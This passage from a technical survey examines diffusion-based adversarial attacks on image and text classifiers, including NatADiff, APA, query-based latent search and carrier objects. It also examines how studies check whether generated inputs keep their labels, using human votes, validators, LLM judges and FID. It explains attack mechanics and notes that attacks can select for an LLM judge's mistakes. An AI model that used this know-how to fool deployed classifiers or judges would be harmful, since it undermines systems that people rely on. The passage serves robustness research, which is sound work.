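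Two measurements support the view that AdvDiff changes its pictures only slightly. Dai and colleagues report a structural similarity of 0.96 for its ImageNet pictures, presumably compared with the unattacked versions, where 1 means identical. Collins and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's outputs over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, which is known to disrupt small perturbations, and the success rate of AdvDiff's guidance fell from 99.6% to 35.2%. If the change is that slight, the label of the unguided picture carries over much as it does for the panda, but the attack then explores little of the space that dropping the distance bound was supposed to open up.

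### Naming both classes in the prompt

Collins and colleagues wanted to generate images that resemble natural errors, which often contain a cue associated with another class. For example, a ResNet-50 mistook a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplough. Their method, NatADiff, therefore tries to add visible features of the wrong class while keeping the true class recognisable.

To get a useful gradient from f, NatADiff gives it the clean-image estimate x̂₀ instead of the noisy xₜ, because a standard classifier has never been trained on noisy images. With Stable Diffusion this estimate is in compressed form, so the gradient also has to go back through the autoencoder's decoder. NatADiff also makes several transformed copies of the estimate, averages f's scores over them and takes the gradient of the log-probability of ỹ. Averaging mostly cancels out perturbations that work only at exact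 pixel positions, while keeping features that look like the wrong class even after a crop or a rotation. The method then scales the gradient to length 1, so that s alone sets the size of the push.

The other part is the prompt. Besides the prompt for the true class, such as "tiger", the model receives one that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". Let v_y be the change in the noise estimate caused by the true-class prompt, and v_both the change caused by the joint prompt. Leaving out the gradient from f, the guided estimate is

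ε̂(xₜ) + (1 − μ) ω v_y + μ ρ v_both.

Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and the mixing weight μ to 0.2, which gives v_y a weight of 6 and v_both a weight of 1.5. At μ = 0, only the true-class prompt remains, as in AdvDiff.

So much interference can push a sample into regions where the denoiser works badly. To correct this, NatADiff repeats some of the denoising. Between steps 800 and 500, counting down from 1,000, it adds noise back after a step and denoises again, five times in all. It uses the gradient from f only from step 700 down. If the finished image doesn't fool f, NatADiff raises s and tries again, up to five times. It takes about 103 seconds per image, compared with 13.5 seconds for AdvDiff's guidance.

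In tests with random wrong classes and ResNet-50 as the attacked classifier, the full method had an average success rate of 56.8% over nine classifiers. The rate fell to 48.7% without the transformed copies and to 52.1% without the joint prompt. At the chosen weight, the method's distinctive joint prompt adds less to the success rate than the image transforms do.

Raising μ to 0.5 brought the average success rate to 69.5% and improved both FID and the Inception Score. But Collins and colleagues saw that large weights produced pictures containing both objects, or only the wrong one. If the intended class is tiger, a sharp image of toilet paper scores well on image quality and counts as a successful attack on any classifier that labels it correctly. They chose 0.2 after looking at the images. Of the automatic scores in their tests, only the distance to a collection of natural errors favoured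 that choice.

### Transfer, and a success made of artefacts

For untargeted attacks, NatADiff picks the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the true class's name, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. The table compares this choice with picking a wrong class at random. Success rates are averages over nine classifiers, including the attacked one, and FID is measured against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

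| Guidance | Attacked classifier | Wrong class | Average success | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff's | ResNet-50 | random | 39.0% | 48.9 | 38.3 |
| AdvDiff's | ResNet-50 | similar | 45.7% | 50.2 | 38.5 |
| NatADiff | ResNet-50 | random | 56.8% | 66.5 | 26.0 |
| NatADiff | ResNet-50 | similar | 68.2% | 51.4 | 43.2 |
| NatADiff | ViT-H | random | 73.2% | 88.0 | 15.3 |
| NatADiff | ViT-H | similar | 69.7% | 53.9 | 31.9 |

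When the true and wrong classes are similar, NatADiff's adversarial examples transfer to other classifiers far better than those made with AdvDiff's guidance, at about the same FID. The errors they cause are also harder to remove by altering the image. Averaging ResNet-50's predictions over altered copies of each image lowered NatADiff's success rate against that classifier only from 99.3% to 96.6%.

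The published baseline for transfer is the average error rate on real photographs, 5.7%. The error rate on Stable Diffusion pictures without any attack would be a fairer baseline for judging how much of the transfer the attack causes, but the comparison doesn't include it. AdvDiff's guidance with random wrong classes fooled other classifiers between 26% and 40% of the time, and it made little difference which classifier supplied the gradient. The 35.2% that remained on ResNet-50 after the transforms falls in the same range. The likeliest explanation is that these classifiers misclassify about a third of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures even without an attack. Some of the prompts may even have described the wrong thing, since ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine. NatADiff clearly adds to this error rate, but the increase is probably much smaller than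 a comparison with 5.7% suggests.

When Collins and colleagues attacked ViT-H, a large vision transformer, with random wrong classes, they got the highest average success in the table but also the worst pictures. ViT-H was the hardest of the nine classifiers to fool by transfer, and the diffusion model could not find a plausible picture that satisfied both the true class and the wrong one, so artefacts appeared. They conclude that these artefacts "artificially inflate" the success rate, since a picture that people can't label doesn't count as an adversarial example. In the one-dimensional illustration, this corresponds to a classifier whose border lies close to people's, so a strong push toward the wrong class leaves no room for a good picture that fools the classifier but not people.

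A small test of guidance strength, with 50 images per setting, is consistent with this. Raising s from 20 to 200 increased the success rate on ViT-H from 30% to 86%, while the Inception Score fell from 3.9 to 2.9. On ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 38% to 96% with no drop in the Inception Score, although FID got worse. Scores from so few images are comparable only with each other.

The images made with similar classes also don't resemble natural errors especially closely. Their FID relative to ImageNet-A, a collection of such errors by Hendrycks and colleagues, was 95.9 for ResNet-50, slightly worse than the 92.7 of AdvDiff's guidance. Only random wrong classes lowered the FID, to 77.3, and those images had lower general quality. Collins and colleagues also plotted ResNet-50's internal features and found that NatADiff's images fall between the true and the wrong class. Because the attack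 used ResNet-50's own gradients, the plot shows where the images lie relative to f's border, but not relative to people's.

In a human check of labels, described in an appendix, 22 people each saw 60 random NatADiff images made against ResNet-50. They said the image showed the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%. This is good evidence that most of the images keep their label at μ = 0.2, and it covers photographs of objects, which are harder to get right than digits. The result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the test used only 148 easily recognisable classes out of 1,000, and naming the true class in the question makes it easier to see. The test also left out the images made against ViT-H, where the artefacts were.

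Labels are also harder to check when the wrong class resembles the true one. Collins and colleagues concede that the classifier's errors can then be subtle, such as confusing two breeds of dog. In a separate experiment on the Oxford Pets dataset of cat and dog breeds, pictures made to fool a ResNet-50 also fooled a vision transformer 35.7% of the time, about twice as often as pictures made with AdvDiff's guidance. Many people couldn't say which breed such a picture shows, and the experiment included no human check of the labels.

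### Tying the image to a photograph

Other attacks start from a photograph to preserve the label and the image quality. They usually use DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards to find a noisy latent that the model will turn back into roughly the same photograph. The attacker then alters the latent, but small changes to it can change the content of the picture.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, treat the problem as a conflict between two rewards, one for looking like the original and one for fooling a substitute classifier. Optimising a weighted sum of the two can raise the second reward by sacrificing the first, which they call reward hacking. Their method, APA, therefore trains in two stages. The "preferences" in the name are the attacker's two goals, which are computed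 automatically, without human ratings.

In the first stage, APA fine-tunes a small set of extra weights, known as LoRA, on the one photograph. The loss is the ordinary denoising error,

E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²,

where zₜ is the noisy latent of the photograph and c the prompt. Afterwards the model tends to return to this photograph even if somebody disturbs the latent. The second stage leaves those weights alone and moves the starting latent, within a fixed bound, to raise the substitute's classification error. Gradients from the substitute also correct each of the last few denoising steps.

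APA handles noise in the classifier's input in its own way. The clean-image estimate is unreliable when there is much noise, so APA mixes it with the latent z₀ of the original photograph:

bₜ z₀ + (1 − bₜ) ẑ₀.

At bₜ = 0.8, the original image makes up four-fifths of the substitute's input, so the substitute's predictions are sensible early on but depend less on what the diffusion model is generating. To reduce overfitting to the substitute, APA also averages gradients over blends of the intermediate estimates and the finished image.

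The first stage makes copying the photograph's label more plausible, but it doesn't remove the conflict. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested two versions of APA, one that approximates the gradient through the chain of denoising steps and one that computes it in full. The full gradient made the attack much stronger but raised FID from 65.2 to 72.0, the worst figure of any unrestricted attack in the comparison. The pictures kept their layout but had visible flaws, such as a distorted brick wall.

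### Querying the classifier during denoising

Chen and colleagues' attack needs score-based access to f rather than a substitute. It inverts a photograph through only the last 5 of 20 denoising steps, so the starting latent is only partly noisy and the photograph keeps its composition. The attack then runs six small searches, one on the starting latent and one after each denoising step. Each search can change any number in the latent by at most 0.1.

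The best of the six search methods they tried estimates a gradient from random nudges. Let S(x) be the log-probability that f gives to its runner-up, the most probable class other than the true one. The search adds a small random nudge ηu to the latent and measures how much S changes, then repeats this for q different nudges and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) Σₖ [S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)]/η · uₖ.

Each nudge gets a positive weight if it helps the runner-up and a negative weight if it hurts it. The search then moves every number in the latent by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of ĝ. Each image takes at most six searches of 120 queries each, or 720 queries in total.

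Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers. The middle column gives the average share of photographs that the classifiers still classified correctly, so a lower share means a stronger attack. The attacks without queries rely on transfer from other classifiers.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
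| APA, approximate gradient | 0 | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA, full gradient | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Latent search | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Latent search | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Latent search, prompt adjusted | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Latent search, runner-up guidance 1.5 | 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| Latent search, runner-up guidance 2.5 | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The plain search with 720 queries beats every transfer attack, and its FID is barely above that of the untouched photographs. However, an attacker who can query f 720 times per image should do better than one who can't query it at all. NatADiff also generates a new image from noise, so it can't get a low FID by staying close to an existing photograph.

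Adversarial training gave little protection. Four adversarially trained classifiers got 9.6% of the images right after the same 720-query attack. Access to probabilities helped the attack a great deal. An attack that uses only the predicted label left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, and more queries made the attack weaker. It moves each image as close to the original as it can while staying just across f's decision boundary, and saving the result as an 8-bit image often moved it back across.

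### Pushing towards the runner-up or adjusting the prompt

The last three rows of the table add guidance from the diffusion model. Runner-up guidance asks f which wrong class is currently the most probable, at a cost of one query per step, and adds the corresponding prompt to the noise estimate:

ε̂(xₜ) + w [ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ)] + s [ε̂(xₜ, ỹ) − ε̂(xₜ)].

AdvDiff's push follows f's gradient, which can lead to a perturbation that nobody notices. Here the direction comes from what the diffusion model has learned about the wrong class, so the push introduces real features of that class. Across the six search methods, this push lowered the remaining accuracy by 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points and raised FID by 2.1 to 9.3.

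The gentler alternative leaves the wrong class out of the prompt. It searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding that favors the runner-up class, using the same kind of random changes and about 60 extra queries per step. With 60 queries per latent search, this lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7.

Adjusting the prompt takes extra queries, and the best search method did better using them on the latent. A similar number of extra queries reduced accuracy to 12.1% when used on the latent, compared with 15.4% when used on the prompt, and FID was slightly lower too. Adjusting the prompt did help weaker search methods. For one that changes a single latent number at a time, accuracy was 55.0% with prompt adjustment and 70.8% without it, at a similar total number of queries.

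Neither kind of guidance achieves much alone. ResNet-50's accuracy was 85.2% with only runner-up guidance and 67.9% with only the adjusted prompt, compared with 20.8% with only the latent search. Most of the errors therefore come from small changes to the latent that are tailored to f. Runner-up guidance makes those changes more effective by bringing the picture closer to the other class, but as a result the picture may no longer match its label.

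Chen and colleagues acknowledge that runner-up guidance can change an image's meaning in unwanted ways, and they used a perceptual distance called LPIPS to measure how far each image strayed from its photograph. The plain search with 720 queries scored 0.107, and guidance at strength 2.5 raised this to 0.164. Adjusting the prompt added at most 0.012 for any search method. Like the FID scores, these results suggest that adjusting the prompt is less likely than guidance to make the original label wrong. They can't confirm it, because no person labelled the images and a change of a given size may fall on the background or on the one feature that separates two classes.

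A toy experiment in the same paper shows the gap. Chen and colleagues drew points from three overlapping bell curves and attacked a small classifier. Runner-up guidance changed the classifier's answer for all 100 starting points, the adjusted prompt for 49 and the search alone for 10. They report only these counts. Because they know the bell curves exactly, they could also have computed how many of the 100 points had become more typical of the runner-up than of their own class, and so how many of the new answers were right.

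## When a generated input keeps its intended label

Nobody can compute the true label of a real photograph or sentence, and collecting human labels is slow and costs money. Researchers who generate inputs from scratch therefore often rely on an argument for trusting the label they requested. In the version that Song and colleagues give, it has three steps:

1. A random output of the generator usually shows the requested class.
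2. The attack stays close to such an output, so the finished input still shows that class.
3. If the classifier f gives a different answer, f is therefore wrong.

The third step can fail even if the first two are true most of the time. It applies only to outputs that f labels differently from the request, and the generator's mistakes are concentrated among these outputs.

### Rare mistakes add up among the successes

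Suppose a generator draws 10,000 digits, 100 of them in the wrong class, and the classifier f misclassifies 0.5% of the other 9,900, or about 50. If f classifies the 100 wrongly drawn digits correctly, its label differs from the requested one on about 150 digits, and only a third of these are adversarial examples. The share is this low, even though the generator is right 99% of the time, because an attacker who keeps only those 150 digits discards nearly all of the correctly drawn ones.

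With a for the share of wrongly drawn outputs and b for f's error rate on the rest, the share of disagreements that are real errors of f is

(1 − a)b / ((1 − a)b + a).

The result depends on how a compares with b. A generator that is accurate enough to test a weak classifier can be nearly useless against a strong one:

| f's error rate | Real errors if 1% of outputs are wrongly drawn | Real errors if 0.1% are wrongly drawn |
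|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% |

The formula assumes that f never assigns the requested class to a wrongly drawn digit. If f did so for half of the wrongly drawn digits in the example, those 50 would no longer count as disagreements, and the share of disagreements that are real errors would rise from a third to a half.

One precaution is to discard doubtful starting images. The genetic search of Maryam and colleagues stops before any mutation if f misclassifies the first image. In the example, this would remove all 150 disagreements, including the 50 real errors. The precaution is partly circular, because it uses the classifier under test to check whether a starting image shows the right class. Still, a starting image of the wrong class passes only if f happens to give it the requested class.

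Even so, fewer than half of the misclassified MNIST digits from their conditional GAN were recognisable and kept their label. Since f had given every starting image the requested label, most of the rest probably became unrecognisable or changed label during the search, which means the second step of the argument failed.

### How optimisation changes the odds

In a random sample, the share of wrongly drawn digits about equals the generator's error rate. A search can produce them more often, because drawing a different digit also lowers the attack loss. It tends to end at a mistake by the classifier f or by the decoder, whichever is easier to reach. Even a decoder that draws the wrong class once in a million random attempts might do so close to many of the starting points. The search is more likely to end at a decoder mistake when f is more accurate, because f's mistakes are then further from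 the starting point. The search by Maryam and colleagues doubles its mutation step after a round without improvement, so it takes the largest steps against the classifiers that are hardest to fool.

Bartoldson and colleagues saw the same problem in ordinary perturbation attacks on their unusually robust CIFAR-10 classifier. They counted an attacked image as valid if two of four people, or one highly confident person, named its original class. Of the 2,629 images, 727 failed this test. In 39% of the failures, or about 280 images, most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the classifier, so the attack had apparently produced a clear picture of another class.

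For text, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) compares a paraphrasing model before and after attack training, using financial news sentences labelled by sentiment. In a small human check of rewrites that fooled the classifier, all of those from the original model kept their label, compared with 59% of those from the trained model. An attack success rate would include the other 41% as successes. The trained model still produced nearly five times as many usable examples, because it fooled the classifier about eight times as often.

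Optimising for an attack can raise or lower the share of generated inputs that keep their intended label. The share rose when Dunn and colleagues trained their digit generator to attack, probably because the ordinary GAN loss still penalised digits of the wrong class. Without such a penalty, the share can collapse, as it did when Ren and colleagues generated film reviews without class discriminators and in the one-number illustration of strong diffusion guidance.

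### Few inputs and many outputs

Song and colleagues argue that a small change to the latent vector z should make the classifier f fail before it makes the generator draw another class. Their generator turns a short z into hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and f turns those pixel values into a few scores. They reason that a function with few inputs and many outputs should be less sensitive to small changes than one with many inputs and few outputs.

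A small example shows why this might be so. Suppose an output adds up 64 inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.1 in either direction can match the signs and move the output by 6.4. The same shifts mostly cancel in a second output with unrelated signs, changing it by only about 0.6 on average. The attacker can find shifts that move a few outputs far in chosen directions, but can't do this for hundreds of unrelated outputs at once.

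The formal proposition is about linear functions, in which each of n outputs is a weighted sum of m inputs. It assumes that the weights are independent random numbers between −K and K. If every input shifts by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is no more than

4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm.

In words, the limit on the average change rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs.

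This is weaker support than it appears. Each output is a sum of m products, none larger than εK, so it can't move by more than εKm, which is the right-hand term of the formula. This limit holds for any weights of this size, independent or not, and for any number of outputs. The left-hand term, which shrinks as n grows, only loosens the limit. The proposition therefore doesn't establish the cancellation in the small example, although that cancellation is real.

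Real generators and classifiers are not linear, and Song and colleagues concede that the extension to non-linear functions is "not rigorously proven". They replace each network with a linear approximation around each input and again assume that its weights are bounded and independent. The weights in a trained decoder are unlikely to be independent, since one latent number can thicken a whole stroke by moving neighbouring pixels together. The classifiers they attacked were also atypical, because their training was meant to make them insensitive to small changes in their many inputs.

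A small average change to an image's pixels can be enough to change its label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of its 784 pixels, an average change of at most 0.026 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Dai and colleagues argue that a GAN's short latent vector makes the image too easy to change.

The human labels are better support for Song and colleagues' conclusion. They matched the requested label for at least 84% of the images in every experiment, but for only about half of the images meant to show the digit 1. Neither the proposition nor the argument about dimensions predicts that difference between digits.

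### What a vote can hide

Human labels also depend on how one combines them. Suppose each person who looks at an image independently gives the intended label with some fixed probability. The table shows how often the image would pass under three rules for five people:

| Chance that one person gives the intended label | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 34% | 8% |
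| 75% | 90% | 63% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

A majority vote is lenient, accepting two-thirds of the images that four people in ten would label differently. Requiring unanimity excludes nearly all of these, but it also excludes 41% of the images that nine people in ten would label as intended, sometimes because a worker clicked carelessly. Song and colleagues' workers were unanimous on only about half of the generated images. Without the same figure for ordinary digits, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from ambiguous images and how much from inattention.

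Whether judges should have to agree unanimously on a label depends on the purpose. In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, a single image is enough to defeat a classifier, so an attacker loses little if the judges reject a few valid ones. The judges can also answer "ambiguous / not obvious", and the defender can appeal. If the purpose is instead to estimate the share of outputs that are valid, requiring unanimity would give too low a figure.

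The answers people can choose from matter as much as the number of votes. If people have to pick one of ten digits, a meaningless scribble gets the intended label about one time in ten by chance. With two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable, this happens half the time. Song and colleagues' "N/A" button removes most of this problem, but people still have no obvious answer for an image that shows two classes.

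Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input "valid" if a person can confidently give it any label from the task. They then check whether a valid input's label is the intended one. If a generator is asked for a 4 and draws a clear 9, the image is valid but has the wrong label. This distinction helps when repairing a generator, because unreadable outputs and readable outputs of the wrong class have different causes.

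### Letting a program check

Riccio and Tonella also tested automatic validators, which are variational autoencoders trained on the same data as the classifier. A validator rejects an image if it reconstructs it badly. One of them uses a threshold chosen to wrongly reject a set share of ordinary images, such as 1%. In a study with five generators and 220 human assessors, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time.

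Such a validator measures how closely an image resembles the training data, so it would accept the clear 9 whatever class the attacker had requested. It can also be too strict. Riccio and Tonella found that validators struggled with simple images that people could recognise but which looked unlike the original dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset may well fail on the same images, so the validator could discard some of the best adversarial examples.

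One could check the class with a second classifier and keep only the outputs to which it gives the intended label. This works well if the generator's mistakes are clear digits of another class, because the second classifier will recognise them. Song and colleagues' results suggest that it would also reject few good examples, since an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 95.1% of the noise-free digits that people had approved. But the 4.9% it would reject fool both classifiers, and an attacker who relies on transfer most wants to keep those examples.

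For a shape halfway between two digits, the second classifier's answer is close to random. Suppose all 100 wrongly drawn digits in the first example were of this kind, f gave none of them the requested class, and the second classifier accepted half. The filtered set would then contain 50 bad digits and at most 50 good ones. The check is also circular if the attack used the second classifier. Song and colleagues hoped that their auxiliary classifier would make different mistakes from f, but they had already trained the generator to produce images that this classifier assigns to the requested class.

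Language models are the usual automatic judges for text. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to decide whether a rewritten text meant the same as the original. On 150 examples, the model's agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63).

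That is reassuring, but Gemini was also one of the attacked models, and a rewrite that misleads it as a target might also mislead it as a judge. The paper checks for favouritism by comparing how often the judge agrees with people on Gemini's answers and on GPT-5 nano's, and finds no clear difference. However, this check tests whether the judge can identify hallucinated answers, not whether it can tell if a rewritten question kept its meaning. A good score on a random sample is also weak evidence of the judge's reliability against an attack that keeps trying until the judge approves, because such an attack selects for the judge's mistakes as well as f's.

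*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether attacks on film reviews had changed their meaning, but the results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, compared with 66.2% of the altered versions from the best of five attacks. The attacks may have changed the true label of about a quarter of the reviews, or they may have misled GPT-4o along with the target model. A language model used this way is itself a classifier, so only people can tell which explanation is right.

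### A second object in the picture

The highest human score for label preservation comes from an attack that adds a second object to the image. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) start with a particular subject, such as one cat or one teapot, and have the image generator FLUX place a less prominent object, which they call the carrier, in the background. The attack then uses the gradient of ResNet-50 to push the whole image towards a chosen wrong class.

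The carrier protects the subject because the method scales the total gradient to a fixed size at every step. Suppose the gradient has size 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the picture. The total size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the subject gets 3/5 of the fixed size. Adding a carrier with a gradient of size 12 raises the total to 13, and the subject's share falls to 3/13. This calculation assumes that the other gradients stay constant, which is not exactly true when the background changes. But in a test with very strong attacks, the subjects stayed closer to their original appearance when there was a carrier.

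The carrier can be an actual object of the wrong class, such as an ambulance when the attacker wants f to output "ambulance", or a lookalike, such as a minivan. A third, hybrid kind adds features of the wrong class to the lookalike. Combining 20 subjects, 30 wrong classes, three kinds of carrier and three ways of building the picture gave 5,400 images. For each image, three annotators chose the best description of its "primary subject" from four options: the subject, the attacker's wrong class and two unrelated classes. The majority chose the subject for 5,398 images, or 99.96%.

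This is good evidence that the subject remains the main thing in the picture. It doesn't show that f's answer is wrong, because the annotators weren't asked what else the picture contains. An annotator who sees a teapot in front of a castle will choose "teapot" but would also agree that there is a castle. The annotators could not answer "both" or "neither". A second question, asking whether the wrong class appears anywhere in the image, would have shown whether f's answer was wrong.

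The automatic results suggest that this matters mainly for carriers that belong to the wrong class:

| How the carrier is added | Carrier | ResNet-50 gives the wrong class | Wrong class in ResNet-50's top five before the attack | Wrong class in other classifiers' top five after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject pasted onto a new background | lookalike | 96.5% | 2% | 7.2% |
| Subject pasted onto a new background | wrong class | 98.0% | 25% | 34.2% |
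| Background repainted, then attacked | lookalike | 95.0% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Background repainted, then attacked | wrong class | 99.7% | 46% | 52.1% |
| Attacked while repainting | lookalike | 29.7% | 1% | 5.1% |
| Attacked while repainting | wrong class | 74.2% | 47% | 55.1% |

When the background contained a real example of the wrong class, ResNet-50 often listed that class among its five best guesses before any attack. The large gains in transfer also come from these pictures. Other classifiers may have recognised the background object, such as a castle, so their answers would be incomplete but not false. When the background contained only a lookalike, the wrong answers are more clearly errors, since "ambulance" describes neither a cat nor the minivan behind it, but these errors hardly transfer to other classifiers.

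Jiang and colleagues have some evidence that ResNet-50 was not merely classifying the second object. They covered the carrier, such as a castle or ambulance, with white in 1,130 successful images of the pasted kind, and the attack still worked in nearly half of them. ResNet-50 stopped predicting the wrong class in the other 52.8%, and this rate was almost the same for carriers of the wrong class (54.6%) as for lookalikes (51.0%).

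The 99.96% is also not a validity rate, because the annotators judged all 5,400 images, including about a fifth that had not fooled ResNet-50. About 79% of the 5,400 both fooled it and had a main subject that people recognised. ResNet-50 could not have classified some of these correctly. One of the 20 subjects is a poop emoji, and ImageNet has no class for it.

### How many altered texts fail human review

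The most widely quoted figure for text comes from the AdvGLUE benchmark. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of attack to five standard language tasks and reported that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well as models. Their own breakdown does not support that description, because automatic filters rejected most of that 90% before anyone read them.

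One automatic filter removed every example that failed to fool all three of the models used to build the benchmark. Another removed texts in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which passed only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original. The published breakdown covers five word-level attacks, and from it one can work out what share of the examples people rejected out of those they saw:

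| Task | Removed by programs | Seen by people | Rejected by people, as a share of those seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 81% | 19% | 71% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 77% | 23% | 58% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 82% | 18% | 70% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 85% | 15% | 68% |

Human reviewers rejected between half and three-quarters of the examples they saw, a poor result for the attacks. Most were rejected because too few workers agreed on any label. Workers clearly agreed on a different label for 17% to 31% of the examples they saw. Attacks that introduce typing errors did much better. On the film reviews, people rejected about 22% of the examples from TextBugger, which misspells words, and between 50% and 65% of those from the other four attacks.

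Some of the rejections reflect worker error and the strict four-of-five rule. Qualified workers were right 80.4% of the time on ordinary entailment examples from MNLI and 89.2% of the time on film reviews. If five such workers made independent mistakes, about a quarter of the ordinary MNLI examples and about 9% of the film reviews would fail the rule. The first automatic filter, which required a text to "fool" all three models, probably raised the rejection rate too. When a text's label has really changed, all three models are likely to give it the new label, so the filter favours texts that the models label correctly.

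A later and larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), gives a milder result. The 378 participants read film and service reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Every altered review had fooled a classifier. Participants gave 71.86% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.78% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28% that Dyrmishi and colleagues count as changed. However, participants had to answer "positive" or "negative", so half of any unreadable reviews would have kept their original label by chance.

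The average combines attacks with very different results. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest replacement words, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For TextFooler and three other attacks, they gave it between 84% and 88% of the time, not significantly different from the rate for unaltered text.

In AdvGLUE, people rejected about 63% of TextFooler's film-review examples. If every altered review had the 85.9% chance of a correct label that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, the four-of-five rule would reject only about 15%, so the rule cannot explain most of the gap. AdvGLUE also selected texts that fool three models, which probably explains part of it. Length may explain more, because AdvGLUE uses single sentences, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' later survey included whole reviews, in which one altered word seldom decides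 the sentiment.

These studies used different texts and rules, so neither is a strict replication of the other, and both concern older word-level attacks. Checks of newer attacks that generate whole sentences have mostly been smaller. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, used four people to judge labels, meaning and naturalness. The closest recent counterpart is Cen and colleagues' check of rewritten false claims, in which experts judged more than half of the rewrites invalid. Fluent rewriting by a modern model therefore does not by itself preserve the label.

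## Whether people take the generated inputs for real ones

A generated picture of a tiger can clearly show a tiger and still look fake. Researchers use the word "realistic" for at least three different properties:

- The input could occur. A camera could have taken the picture, or a person could have written the sentence.
- The input resembles the training data.
- People don't notice that anyone has altered it.

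An input can have one of these properties and lack another. Someone could easily write a 7 in gold ink on blue paper, but it would not look like the white-on-black digits of MNIST. The altered panda passes for an untouched photograph, although no camera would record that exact pattern of noise. Greyscale photographs are common, but Fazlija and colleagues told participants in SCOOTER, their study of altered images, to count greyscale photographs as modified.

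### What FID compares

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures resemblance between two sets of images. The Inception network turns every image into 2,048 numbers, called features. FID compares the features' means and covariances (how much they vary, separately and together):

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2)),

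where m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and m_w and C_w those for the real ones. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

FID does detect gross damage. It rose steadily when Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of celebrities. But it compares only the means and covariances of the features. Suppose that a feature is 4 in half of the real images and 6 in the other half, while in the generated images it is 5 in three-quarters, 3 in an eighth and 7 in an eighth. Both sets have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance is zero, although the two sets have no values in common.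 *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) makes the same point with a bell curve and a flat distribution.

A low FID doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and adjusted 512 images until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like static, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. No ordinary generator would produce such a set.

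The real photographs scored so badly because small sets inflate FID. When Chen compared real CIFAR images with other real CIFAR images, the FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if they come from sets of the same size.

Another weakness of FID is that its features come from Inception, which was trained to recognise objects. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) notes that this training favours features that ignore texture, sharpness and local coherence, to which people are sensitive. The best generators now score better on FID than real validation photographs, yet according to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. FID can also be too harsh, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites work by Stein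 and colleagues in which it rated diffusion models' faces less favourably than people did. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that how well FID tracks image quality also depends on the set of real images chosen for comparison.

### Perfect images with the wrong labels

Suppose a generator exactly reproduces 500 real 4s and 500 real 9s, but draws a 9 whenever the user requests a 4 and a 4 whenever the user requests a 9. FID is zero because the generated and real images are the same 1,000 pictures, even though every label is wrong.

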